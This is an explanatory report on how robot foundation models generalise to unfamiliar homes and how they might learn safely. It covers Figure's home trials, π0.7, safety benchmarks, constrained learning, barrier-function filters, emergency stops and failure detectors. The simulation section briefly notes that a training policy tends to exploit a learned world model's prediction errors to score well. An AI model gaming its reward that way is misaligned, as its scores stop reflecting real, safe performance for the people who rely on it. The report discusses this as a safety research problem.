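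Rivière and Denain's threshold for a large consumer market is a 90% success rate. To put away all 14 toys that often, the robot would need to succeed with each toy 99.2% of the time, so its failure rate per toy would have to fall to about an eighth of its present level.

With 420 trials, chance alone could move the overall rate by about five percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger, because trials in the same home share the same floor, furniture and light. Figure made the evaluation blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), which usually means the scorers did not know which model was controlling the robot.

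爱范儿 also reports the company's statement that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because with about 14 trials per home, even a robot with a 20% success rate would succeed at least once in 96% of homes. How much the success rate varied between homes would be more useful to a buyer, who will use the robot in only one.

Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), also posted a four-hour video of the robot at work. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes footage in which folding four towels took more than five minutes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours, so the video probably shows a selection, and the trial counts are better evidence of how often the robot succeeds.

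### What was new to the robot

This test used familiar chores in new homes with new objects. Figure trained a separate policy for each chore on examples from other places, then used the same three policies in all 30 homes without adjusting them. It bought or set aside the toys, towels and bedding in advance. An AI model checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores, and people reviewed the result. The robot worked with the sofas, beds and tables already in the homes.

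Figure pretrained each policy on Index, its collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second. That is roughly 50,000 hours a day before Figure filters out duplicates and poor recordings. Even 1.9% of a single day's uploads would be nearly 1,000 hours, so the model may have learned from many people folding towels.

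The homes may also have been easier than most. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) describes them as still looking like 30 well-lit show homes. A home rented for a test probably has less clutter than a family's, and no children or pets in the way. On the other hand, Figure's robot had to walk, squeeze past furniture and reach for objects at different heights, while a tabletop robot arm can stay in place.

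### Why the comparison with 8% needs care

Figure credits Index with the rise from 8% to 56%. (Its text gives the lower rate as 9%, but 35 successes in 420 trials is 8.3%.) Both sets of policies had the same design, training method and data for the chores, and Figure tested them under the same conditions, so the difference almost certainly comes from the pretraining.

But the 8% policies were trained from random initial weights, and few companies would now put such a policy in a robot. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network already trained on images and text. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining on human behaviour is far better than no pretraining, not that robots in unfamiliar homes became seven times more successful in a year.

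The comparison with Helix 02, an older policy, is more informative about progress. Figure trained Helix 02 on data from one place and tested it there on the same task. Helix 2.5 achieved a similar success rate across 30 new homes with half as much task data, 腾讯科技 reports. For that task, general human recordings replaced data from the site. This matters commercially because a company cannot easily collect demonstrations in each customer's home before the robot starts work.

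It also suggests that unfamiliar surroundings explain only some of the failures. If a robot with training data from the site did no better, many of the failures must come from the difficulty of the chores themselves. To separate the two causes, Figure would have to test Helix 2.5 in homes where it had trained and compare its success rates there with those in new homes.

Figure also says it found a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of training data and the quality of the result. It trained four models on one, two, four and eight units of Index data. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. The error of the model trained on the most data could be predicted from the other models' results to within 0.54% of the range between the best and worst errors.

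The law describes the error in predicted movements, which has no simple link to how often the robot finishes a chore. If the failure rate per toy halved, from 6.3% to 3.2%, the robot would complete the toy chore 64% of the time instead of 40%. Halving the rate three times would raise that to about 90%. Figure cannot work out from the error curve alone how many doublings of data each halving would need.

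极客公园 reports that two competitors criticised the results. Tony Zhao, who heads Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot fails nearly half the time, and wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems at another company, argued that the figures prove that imitation learning does not generalise.

Zhao's criticism is fair, but Ensslen's is too strong. Ensslen counts a skill as general only if it works every time in a new place, a standard that no robot meets even in familiar places. Policies with Index succeeded almost seven times as often as those without it in homes that were new to both, although both had the same examples of each chore, so something in the recordings evidently transferred. Both critics also have products that compete with Figure's.

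### New robot arms and new tasks

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* argued that the biggest challenge in robotics was doing even simple tasks in new settings, rather than feats of agility or dexterity. The company's robots cleaned kitchens in homes that were not in the training data, closing cabinets, putting items in a drawer, wiping up a spill and moving dishes to the sink.

The company's next major test was broader. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not trained in, with 14 sequences of three to six instructions. It followed a much larger share of the instructions than either π0.5 or the intermediate model, π0.6. But the researchers scored each instruction separately, which is more lenient than Figure's scoring. A robot that followed 90% of instructions would complete a sequence of six only 53% of the time.

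The team also tested whether π0.7 could transfer a skill between robots by having it fold a T-shirt with two large industrial arms. Most of its folding data came from a small, light pair of arms, and none came from the large ones. It succeeded 80% of the time. People controlling the small arms usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. With the large arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits their shape better, so it did more than replay recorded movements.

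For comparison, ten experienced operators tried the same task by teleoperation and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms before. π0.7 therefore matched skilled people on their first attempts with unfamiliar equipment, but not a person folding a shirt by hand or an operator who had practised on those arms for a week.

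Entirely new tasks are harder. Although the team had collected no robot data for them, π0.7 could do some short ones on request, such as pressing the plunger of a cafetière, scooping rice into a cooker or wiping headphones. When a task had several stages and took up to five minutes, a single request such as "cook a sweet potato" did not work, and a person had to coach the robot through it step by step.

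With this coaching, π0.7 could load an air fryer, empty one and toast a bagel. Earlier models did very poorly with the same help because they could not follow the instructions well enough. On five tasks, a network trained on coaching sessions roughly matched the human coach. π0.7 therefore seems to have already had many of the necessary movements but lacked a plan for combining them. For an employer, explaining a job in words would be much cheaper than demonstrating it hundreds of times by teleoperation.

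Ai and colleagues put π0.7's overall success rate at 60% to 80% on new tasks and new combinations of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks. They warn that nobody can be sure what is new to a model trained on so much data. For example, the robot data contained no air-fryer loading, but recordings of people and data from outside the company showed similar appliances in other contexts. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces. That is reasonable, but success at a supposedly new task may then depend on how close its pieces are to something in the data.

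Variety in the data seems to matter more than volume. π0.7 got much worse at the short new tasks when the team removed the most varied fifth of its robot data, while removing a random fifth reduced its performance far less. Index is also varied. According to 爱范儿, every 1,000 hours of it contain 373 different tasks and 116 environments.

Two more recent models aim at similar flexibility. Li reports that Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, considers GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, the best result so far on learning a new task from a single demonstration. In October the start-up Dream Labs released Dream-1, which the company says can control two-armed robots that are new to the model, on new tasks and in new places. According to Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), anyone can connect a suitable robot to the model over the internet, from $3 an hour. If so, outsiders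 can test whether Dream-1 works in their own kitchens, which they could not do with Helix 2.5.

### How the robots fail

The most common handling error, a missed grasp, is often harmless. In one of Figure's clips, the robot missed the last object on the floor, then approached it from another angle and picked it up. Helix 2.5 can also step back, change its stance or walk to the other side of the bed when something goes wrong. These recoveries take time, though, and Figure counted any trial that exceeded the time limit as a failure.

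A worse failure is repeating the same unsuccessful movement, which 极客公园 describes as a typical weakness of VLAs in situations their training did not cover. A short memory makes this more likely. π0.7's camera history covers only a few seconds. If the robot tried a stuck drawer ten seconds ago and the drawer looks the same now, the model's camera images contain no record of the attempt, and it may well pull the handle the same way again. The random noise that starts each movement adds some variety but probably doesn't lead to a new plan.

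Robots also choose the wrong target because they repeat patterns from their training data. Ai and colleagues tested this with a table-clearing task. In the training data, rubbish always went into the rubbish bin and dishes into a tub. When told to do the opposite, earlier models tended to ignore the instruction and repeat the trained pattern, while π0.7 did much better. π0.7 also had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the reverse, and it needed generated pictures of each subgoal to succeed. Such errors can be hard to spot because the robot completes the wrong task smoothly.

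Some robots stop, perhaps because of the copied pauses that Zeng and colleagues studied. A stationary robot is usually safe, but someone has to notice it and restart it.

Changes in layout and appearance are another common cause of failure. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tested several models on increasingly unfamiliar object layouts, instruction wording and visual conditions. The share of attempts that were both successful and safe fell steadily as the layout or visual conditions changed. Ordinary rewording had fairly little effect, but both success and safety dropped sharply under deliberately hostile conditions. A home robot will meet new layouts and lighting every day, so these changes matter most outside the laboratory. They may explain why Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policy stopped working after people reorganised the laboratory.

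### Why benchmark scores are higher

On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, the best policies succeed in about 98% of attempts. Helix 2.5 had a 56% success rate in real homes. These results are compatible because LIBERO mostly tests policies on tasks they have practised. Researchers usually train a policy on demonstrations of each task, then test it in the same simulated scenes with the objects moved slightly, without changing the room or lighting or simulating a worn gripper.

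LIBERO's simulated tasks consist mainly of picking things up, putting them down and opening drawers, which a robot can do largely by sight. A high score is therefore a poor guide to performance on jobs that depend on touch, such as seating a connector or holding a wet glass. Simulators are least accurate at modeling this kind of contact, so harder simulated tasks would only partly solve the problem. Once several models score 98%, the benchmark is also of little use for comparing them.

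Benchmark rankings can also be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model, briefly led the RoboDojo robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra can specify exact gripper positions directly, whereas earlier general models gave instructions to a separate robot policy. But it has to pause for seconds between movements, which makes it too slow to catch a sliding cup, though it can still do tasks like stacking blocks. A Yale doctoral student told Williams that Astra was "not very useful" at present.

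Astra's result is still important for transfer because general models bring broad knowledge of objects and goals to a task. Roboticists disagree about whether these models will replace specialised policies. Astra is too large to run on a robot, so a robot using it would need a small onboard model for when the connection fails.

Most benchmarks check only whether the objects end up in the right place, so they miss damage done along the way. Researchers call an attempt that meets the goal but causes or risks harm an *unsafe success*, and three benchmarks from 2026 test for these.

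*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) writes each safety rule as a limit and measures how far the robot is from breaking it at every moment. Suppose the rule is that the contact force *F* must stay below a limit *τ*. The margin at time *t* is then

*ρ*(*t*) = (*τ* − *F*(*t*)) / *τ*.

A positive margin means the robot is within the limit. With a limit of 20 newtons, a gentle push of 5 newtons gives a margin of 0.75, and a blow of 50 newtons gives −1.5. In one of the benchmark's LIBERO examples, the robot hit something with too much force during a single control step and then completed the task. LIBERO's normal scoring would count that attempt as an ordinary success. In another example, from a simulated kitchen, the robot pushed aside an object unrelated to the task and left it there.

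ForesightSafety-VLA also measures how long a robot remains in danger. In one attempt, the arm lifted a pot but passed through a hot area and crossed a boundary it should have stayed behind. The heat never reached the level that would have stopped the robot at once, but it built up while the arm stayed close to the limit. A check for single violations would have missed this buildup.

*SafeStage* (2026) also checks for hazards before and after the task. Its 97 tasks include hazards the robot must remove before it starts and hazards it may leave behind. For instance, the robot should move a knife lying on top of a box before it lifts the box. A pan left on the hob with its handle over the edge would count as a hazard left behind. The benchmark tests four trained policies in three ways: with the plain instruction, with a general reminder to be safe, and with a warning about the specific danger.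 Comparing the results distinguishes robots that can avoid a hazard once told about it from robots that cannot avoid it even then.

Figure's scoring is stricter than LIBERO's because a safety intervention counts as a failure. But that rule depends on a person seeing the danger in time. Under the published rules, a robot that scratched a table while collecting toys could apparently still pass if nobody stopped it. The 56% therefore measures finished chores, and the rate of chores finished without any damage could be lower.

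### How much of the gap remains

Robots have improved most at practised tasks. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Generalist cut the average failure rate on its three tasks from 36% to 1%. Success rates in new homes have also improved, but they started much lower. Figure's robot failed 44% of its chores with human recordings, compared with 92% without them. By the calculation used in the table of chores, failures per item fell three- to fourfold, from 19% to 6% for toys and from 46% to 11% for towels.

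In folding tests, Sunday's robot failed with about one garment in 110, while Figure's probably failed with about one towel in nine, or 12 times as often. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison. Figure's robot also had to put each towel in a basket, and it stood on two legs in a room it had never entered. Still, the gap suggests that home robots must cut their errors roughly tenfold to be as dependable in a stranger's house as the best robots are at a task they have practised.

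Robots now need less data from each new place. Figure's robot needed none and matched an older policy that had depended on such data. Teaching new tasks also takes less effort, now that a person can talk π0.7 through some of them, but it fails 20% to 40% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, at least twice its failure rate on many familiar ones.

None of these success rates was measured outdoors. Homes differ from one another, but they have flat floors, dry air and furniture of fairly standard heights. A farm robot has to cope with mud, wind and leaves that hide the fruit, and an inspection robot may work in rain or in the dark. Only three of 12 teams completed the outdoor firefighting event in Beijing, which suggests the difficulty, but some of the robots had human guidance, so the result is not comparable to Figure's 56%. To measure a comparable outdoor rate, a company would have to test a single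 fixed model at 30 unfamiliar farms or building sites and publish every attempt.

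## Can robots learn from their own mistakes without doing harm?

Figure's humanoid failed 44% of its chores in unfamiliar homes. It could improve by practising in them, but some of its practice would break things or hurt someone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) calls this the problem of safe exploration. A learning agent sometimes has to try actions that don't look best on present information to find out what they do. A bad experiment in a video game loses points, but a robot helicopter may fly into the ground, which can't be undone.

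Common learning algorithms do nothing to avoid trials that could do harm. One, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action a fixed share of the time. A robot that chooses 50 movements a second and picks 1% of them at random makes a random movement every two seconds on average. Amodei and colleagues warn that more purposeful exploration could be worse, since a robot that pursues one bad plan for a minute can do more damage than one that makes an occasional random movement.

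Engineers often try to prevent dangerous mistakes by hard-coding an override. An autonomous helicopter's software, for instance, can take over and climb whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is not the case in a kitchen. Amodei and colleagues list several alternatives: learning from demonstrations first, exploring in simulation, exploring only where the robot can recover from any mistake, and asking a person before a risky action. But a person can't check every action, because a learning robot may act too often or too fast.

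### A limit on average harm

The simplest precaution is to subtract points for harm, but a robot may still learn to cause harm if doing so earns more points than it loses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a 100-point penalty for a collision. If a delivery robot earns one point per parcel, and a risky shortcut lets it deliver 150 extra parcels for every collision, the shortcut raises its score.

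Researchers therefore usually keep reward and harm separate, in what they call a constrained Markov decision process. At each step *t* the robot earns a reward *r*(*t*) and incurs a cost *c*(*t*). Training looks for the policy that

maximises the average of Σ*r*(*t*), subject to the average of Σ*c*(*t*) ≤ *d*,

where each sum runs over one task and *d* is the limit on harm. Extra parcels can no longer pay for a collision.

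The weakness is in the word "average". *SteinGate* (2026) points out that a policy can meet the limit by balancing rare catastrophes against a large number of safe runs. Suppose the limit is ten cents of damage per task, and two robots both meet it:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Breaks a $1 plate in one task in 10 | Starts a $10,000 fire in one task in 100,000 |
| Average over all tasks | $0.10 | $0.10 |
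| Average over the worst 10% of tasks | $1 | $1 |
| Average over the worst 1% of tasks | $1 | $10 |

The last two rows show conditional value at risk, which *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits instead of the plain average. A limit of $2 on the worst 1% of tasks would rule out Robot B, but the same limit on the worst 10% would not. To apply either limit correctly, the team has to know about the risk of fire. If it trains Robot B on 1,000 tasks, there is a 99% chance that no fire occurs and every estimate of the damage is zero.

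*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable and sets the limit on harm at zero. Harm scores cannot be negative, so a policy meets that limit only if it never causes harm. But the limit applies to the finished policy, not to training. The method assumes that training happens in simulation or somewhere that contains the damage, so it does not solve safe exploration.

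Violations during training are hard to avoid with this approach. A common algorithm penalizes harm and increases the penalty as long as average harm is above the limit, so the robot has to exceed the limit before the penalty goes up. If the robot's violation rate falls steadily from 10% to zero over 10,000 practice tasks, it commits about 500 violations.

### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes any command that would break a rule. It works from the start of training, however bad the policy is. One common kind uses a *control barrier function*, whose value *h* is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger.

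Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person. If *D* is the distance between them in metres, then *h* = *D* − 0.5. The filter lets *h* shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. In the form given by *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), the rate of change of *h* must be at least −*αh*, where *α* is a constant called the gain. If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed *v*, *h* falls at the rate *v*, so the rule becomes

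*v* ≤ *α*(*D* − 0.5).

With a gain of 1 per second, a robot 1.5 m away may approach at no more than 1 m/s. If the policy outputs 1.4 m/s, the filter lowers it to 1 m/s, the nearest permitted speed. The filter does not change an output of 0.6 m/s, which is already within the limit. A robot that always approaches as fast as the rule permits will be 87 cm away after one second, 64 cm after two and 55 cm after three, and will never reach 50 cm.

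This guarantee holds only if the robot always has a command that satisfies the rule. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, a robot 1.5 m away has to back off at 0.2 m/s, which it can't do with a wall behind it. The calculation also assumes the robot can change speed instantly. To follow the limit from 1.5 m, the robot has to brake at 1 m/s² from the start, and the robot sprinters that hit a barrier in Beijing show that legged robots cannot always brake in the space they have.

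The filter also depends on a correct distance, but real robots work from an estimate. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) notes that the estimation error can be substantial. Suppose the software overestimates every distance by 30 cm. When the person is 1.2 m away, it reports 1.5 m, and the filter permits 1 m/s instead of 0.7. About 1.2 seconds later, the robot crosses the half-metre line at 0.3 m/s. It slows to a halt about 20 cm from the person, though its records show that it stayed at least half a metre away.

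The usual remedy is to tighten the rule. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out a version that stays safe despite measurement errors and tested it on a Segway that used a stereo camera to estimate its position. In the simplest case, if the error is never more than *e*, the filter subtracts it:

*v* ≤ *α*(*D* − *e* − 0.5).

With the error bound *e* at 30 cm, a robot that measures 1.5 m may approach at 0.7 m/s, which is safe even if the true distance is 1.2 m. However, it always stops at a measured 80 cm, even when the measurement is right. With an error bound of 1 m, it could not approach at all from a measured 1.5 m.

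An error bound doesn't help if the camera completely misses a person, such as a toddler behind a sofa. A filter also covers only the dangers that someone has expressed as a formula. Distance to a person is easy to express this way, but the danger of a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a hob is much harder. Filters therefore protect well against a few serious, well-understood hazards, such as collisions and excessive force, but poorly against other hazards in a home.

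### Why an off switch may not be safe

The last resort for most machines is to cut the power. A wheeled robot then stays where it is, and a fixed arm with brakes holds its position. A two-legged robot balances by constantly moving its joints, so without power it falls.

If an emergency stop makes a humanoid robot fall, the fall can be more dangerous than the movement the stop was meant to end. A 60 kg humanoid walking at 1 m/s has 30 joules of kinetic energy. If it collapses and its centre of mass drops by 80 cm, it releases about 470 joules, nearly 16 times as much, and it may land on the person who pressed the button.

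A biped needs a way to stop that keeps some of its software running to avoid falling. For example, the balance-error detector that WPI-CMU used in 2015 froze the arms while the balance controller kept running. A humanoid could also sit down, kneel or lean on something before it cuts its own power. These methods all need time and working motors, so they don't help when the battery fails or a leg breaks.

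Current safety standards fit humanoid robots poorly. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 halts the machine and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts the machine but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was written for machines that are safe without power. A standing humanoid can comply safely only if it gets down to a stable position before the power is cut.

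ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants in the home. It requires makers to assess and reduce the risk from hazards such as instability, but it was not written for general-purpose humanoids. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that have to balance actively, which would address instability in workplaces but not in homes. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess any safety component that keeps changing its behaviour through machine learning. That gives makers a reason to keep safety filters fixed and let only the policy learn.

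### Practice on real robots

The best-documented case of a robot foundation model improving through its own practice is π\*0.6, which Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call the training method Recap. It combines reinforcement learning with human corrections:

1. The robot attempts a task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
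2. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is finished. Failed attempts get a very low value.
3. Software uses these predictions to calculate each action's *advantage*, or how much better things went than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with a label on each action showing whether its advantage was high enough to count as positive. Human corrections always get the positive label.
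5. When the robot goes back to work, the software supplies the positive label every time, so the policy produces the kind of action that helped before.

Each step costs one point, so the advantage over a stretch of *N* steps is

*A* = −*N* + *V*(after) − *V*(before),

where *V* is minus the predicted number of remaining steps. Suppose the value function predicts 500 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 430. The robot has saved 20 steps, and *A* = −50 − 430 + 500 = 20. If it fumbles and the later prediction is 480, *A* is −30.

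| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Success above 90% after one round; output per hour up 50% after two |
| Fold one T-shirt, collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |
| Assemble packaging boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions | Output per hour doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
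| Make espresso; fold varied laundry | Autonomous attempts and corrections | Output per hour more than doubled; failures roughly halved |

The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The T-shirt results are the clearest evidence that the robot can learn from its mistakes, since it improved without new demonstrations or corrections.

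A longer task can take a lot of human work, as the boxes show. Operators intervened in 720 of the 1,920 attempts across the two rounds. If every attempt had run to the ten-minute limit, that would be 320 hours of robot time for a single task. Output fell after the first round. People also had to judge the outcomes and reset the scene, which Amin and colleagues name as a limitation.

Recap does not measure harm separately. The reward depends on speed and on whether the task succeeded, so damage counts only if the person marking the attempt treats it as a failure. Spilling the coffee or dropping the espresso machine's filter holder counted as failures. A scratch on the table might not, and a reward for speed gives the robot no reason to avoid one. The practice was fairly safe because the two arms were fixed in place, people were nearby, and the robot explored cautiously. It relied on small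 random variations in its movements and on the operators' corrections, so it rarely tried anything far from what it had already learned. This caution also makes it unlikely to discover a much better method.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Recap to a humanoid robot for shops that runs on NVIDIA's GR00T model. As in Physical Intelligence's work, each round of training restarts from the original model and uses all the experience collected so far, so that errors do not build up from one round to the next.

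In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) let a trained model attempt tasks, collect the failed attempts, and train a second action generator on those alone. At run time, the software compares the two generators' proposals and steers the robot away from the proposal from the failure-trained generator. Zheng and colleagues report higher success rates on short and long tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The method needs a supply of failures, so it suits harmless mistakes such as missed grasps much better than dangerous ones such as fires.

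### Alarms before a failure

A robot that learns by practising would do less damage if it could detect that an attempt was going wrong and stop in time. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) adds two warning signals to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and neither needs examples of failure.

An alarm sounds when either of two scores passes its threshold. The first score measures how unusual the situation is by comparing the network's internal values with those it produced on the training data. Each difference is divided by the normal spread and squared, so if a value is normally 10, give or take 2, and is now 16, it adds (6/2)², or 9, to the score. The second score measures how much consecutive plans disagree. These plans overlap because a vision-language-action (VLA) model replans before it finishes a chunk of actions, and if they repeatedly disagree, the robot is probably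 in trouble.

VLA-TuG, described in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses a small network to predict failures from the VLA's internal values. The network was trained on successful and failed attempts. The training data included only the part of each failed attempt before things went wrong, so that the network would learn what leads to a failure instead of what one looks like afterwards. It also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a wrong target.

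| Detector and test | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-FAIL, real kitchen task, X-VLA model | 100% | 14% |
| VLA-FAIL, real drawer task, π0.5 | 69% | 33% |
| VLA-FAIL, real mixer task, π0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| VLA-TuG, simulated tasks seen in training | 58% | 10% |
| VLA-TuG, new simulated tasks | 37% | 16% |

VLA-TuG gets credit only for alarms that come before the failure, which is a harder test than VLA-FAIL's. With a target of at most 20% false alarms, it could catch about 78% of failures on new tasks, but with false alarms on 59% of the successes.

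The VLA-FAIL results vary so much partly because the team set the thresholds on only 20 successful attempts. With a target of 5% false alarms, each threshold is the highest score among those 20, so one unusual success can raise it enough that many failures go undetected. Both scores can also miss a robot that fails confidently, for example by ignoring an instruction and smoothly doing something else.

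VLA-TuG's calibration can return no threshold if the data don't support the requested error rates. At the 20% target, this happened in seven of 14 runs. In the other seven, VLA-TuG kept false alarms below 20% on new tasks in five. A standard method set a threshold in all 14 runs but kept false alarms below 20% on new tasks in only three.

False alarms become a bigger problem as robots improve. If a share *f* of attempts fail, and the detector catches a share *s* of them and raises false alarms on a share *q* of successes, the chance that an alarm is real is

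*fs* / (*fs* + (1 − *f*)*q*).

At VLA-TuG's detection and false-alarm rates on familiar tasks, about 81% of alarms would be real for a robot that fails 44% of the time, but only about 5% would be real for a robot that fails 1% of the time. People who answer 19 false alarms for every real one will probably stop paying attention. Supervisors in DARPA's underground contest similarly missed genuine detections because they received too many messages.

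The robot's response to an alarm is the least developed part. VLA-FAIL only raises the alarm. Seligmann and colleagues leave human takeover to future work and warn against relying on VLA-FAIL alone for safety around people. VLA-TuG pauses the policy, moves the arm towards the right place and lets the policy continue. In one demonstration, a real arm that would have missed a toy mushroom picked it up after such a correction, but Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often the corrections work. Pausing is easy for an arm on a table, but a walking humanoid would need one of the controlled stops described above.

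### Practice in simulation

A robot in a simulator can fall or start a fire thousands of times without hurting anyone. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting a robot learn about danger there and then having it explore more cautiously in the real world. Engineers can also make a known rare hazard common in the simulator, for instance by putting a child in the robot's path in one trial in ten instead of one in ten thousand, so they don't have to wait for it to occur in somebody's home.

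But the simulator can't prepare a robot for hazards that the simulator's builders left out, such as a floor polish that makes the robot's feet slip or a dog that attacks moving hands. Many household accidents also involve contact, which simulators model least accurately.

A *learned world model*, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a robot's cameras would show after a given action, avoids some of the hand-building. A policy can practise on these predictions, and the model can represent cloth or food without anyone writing the physics. But the model learns mostly from what happened in the recordings, and people's recordings of their housework rarely include accidents such as kitchen fires. When the policy tries something unlike the recordings, the prediction is a guess, and it may show a harmless result for a dangerous action. Training makes this worse because it steers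 the policy towards high-scoring actions, and it tends to find ones that score well only because the model's predictions are wrong.

Practice in simulation can remove many common mistakes before a robot works near people, but showing that the remaining mistakes are rare takes hours of operation in real places.

### The cost of a rare fault

Suppose a home robot has a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours of work. To see ten cases, a company needs about 100,000 robot-hours. One robot working eight hours a day would take 34 years, and 1,000 robots would take less than two weeks. Even with ten cases, the company could estimate the fault rate only to within a factor of about two.

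The company then has to show that its correction works. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 hours without the fault to show that the fault is rarer than before, and 300,000 hours to show that it is at least ten times rarer. Those hours must all come from one version of the policy. If the company retrains its robots every week, a fleet of 1,000 logs 56,000 hours on each version, which is enough to rule out only faults more frequent than about once in 19,000 hours. If a robot learns continuously, its safety record goes out of date because its policy keeps changing.

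Companies can learn faster by recording near misses, such as when a robot comes within 60 cm of a person and the minimum allowed distance is 50 cm, or when it grips a glass almost hard enough to break it. Near misses do no harm and are much more common than accidents. The navigation method that limits risk in the worst share of tasks uses the same idea in training, where it penalizes the robot before it actually collides. Near misses are less useful for learning about faults that give no warning, such as a joint that suddenly breaks.

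Rare faults show up quickly in a large fleet because many households are exposed to them. With 100,000 robots working two hours a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours happens 20 times a day. Customers will probably accept a spilled drink in return for a robot that keeps improving. But ten cases of a humanoid falling on someone are ten injuries, and a faulty update could cause them all in one day.

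The first customers bear most of this risk, along with their children, visitors and cleaners, while the company gets the data and later customers get a safer robot. A buyer can consent to a robot that sometimes breaks plates, but can't really consent for visitors and others who never agreed to take part.

Companies can shift some of the risk back to themselves. They can collect the first tens of thousands of hours in rented homes, as Figure did on a small scale, or with paid testers who know what they are agreeing to. They can start with light, slow robots on wheels, exclude tasks that involve hot liquids or knives, and allow each new skill only after enough hours without a serious fault. This approach resembles the gradual pilot services that Kalra and Paddock recommended for driverless cars. It delays the hardest and most valuable jobs, but without it companies would discover the worst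 faults in customers' homes.

The law also affects who pays for injuries. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A maker whose robot learns something dangerous in a customer's kitchen will therefore find it hard to argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. But compensation comes only after an injury, and the injured person must still show that the robot was defective, which may depend on logs that only the maker holds.

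## When do forecasters expect robots to do ordinary physical work?

When household robots start injuring people often depends on when they are good enough to sell in large numbers. Forecasts of this differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. A laboratory may be able to build a robot for some job years before anyone can buy one, and most households may not own one until much later. Several well-known AI forecasts also leave out physical work, even when they refer to "all tasks".

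### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences answered a survey about the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) combined their answers into a probability curve for each of 32 milestones, three of which need a robot body. The dates below are when the combined forecast gives a milestone a 50% chance of having been reached.

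| Milestone | Forecast | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 5.6 years (early 2022) | Folds well, but probably still too slowly |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose hardware | 8.4 years (late 2024) | Probably not met, since unfamiliar small parts are still hard |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 11.8 years (early 2028) | As good as met in April 2026 |

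The forecast about running was too cautious. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (China Today, 2026) reports that a humanoid called Flash navigated by itself at a half-marathon in Beijing on 19 April 2026 and finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that only six of 21 robots finished the same race a year earlier. All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide the robots throughout. Flash's average pace would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than anyone has ever run it. That is enough to count the milestone as reached, about two years early, without a race against a champion.

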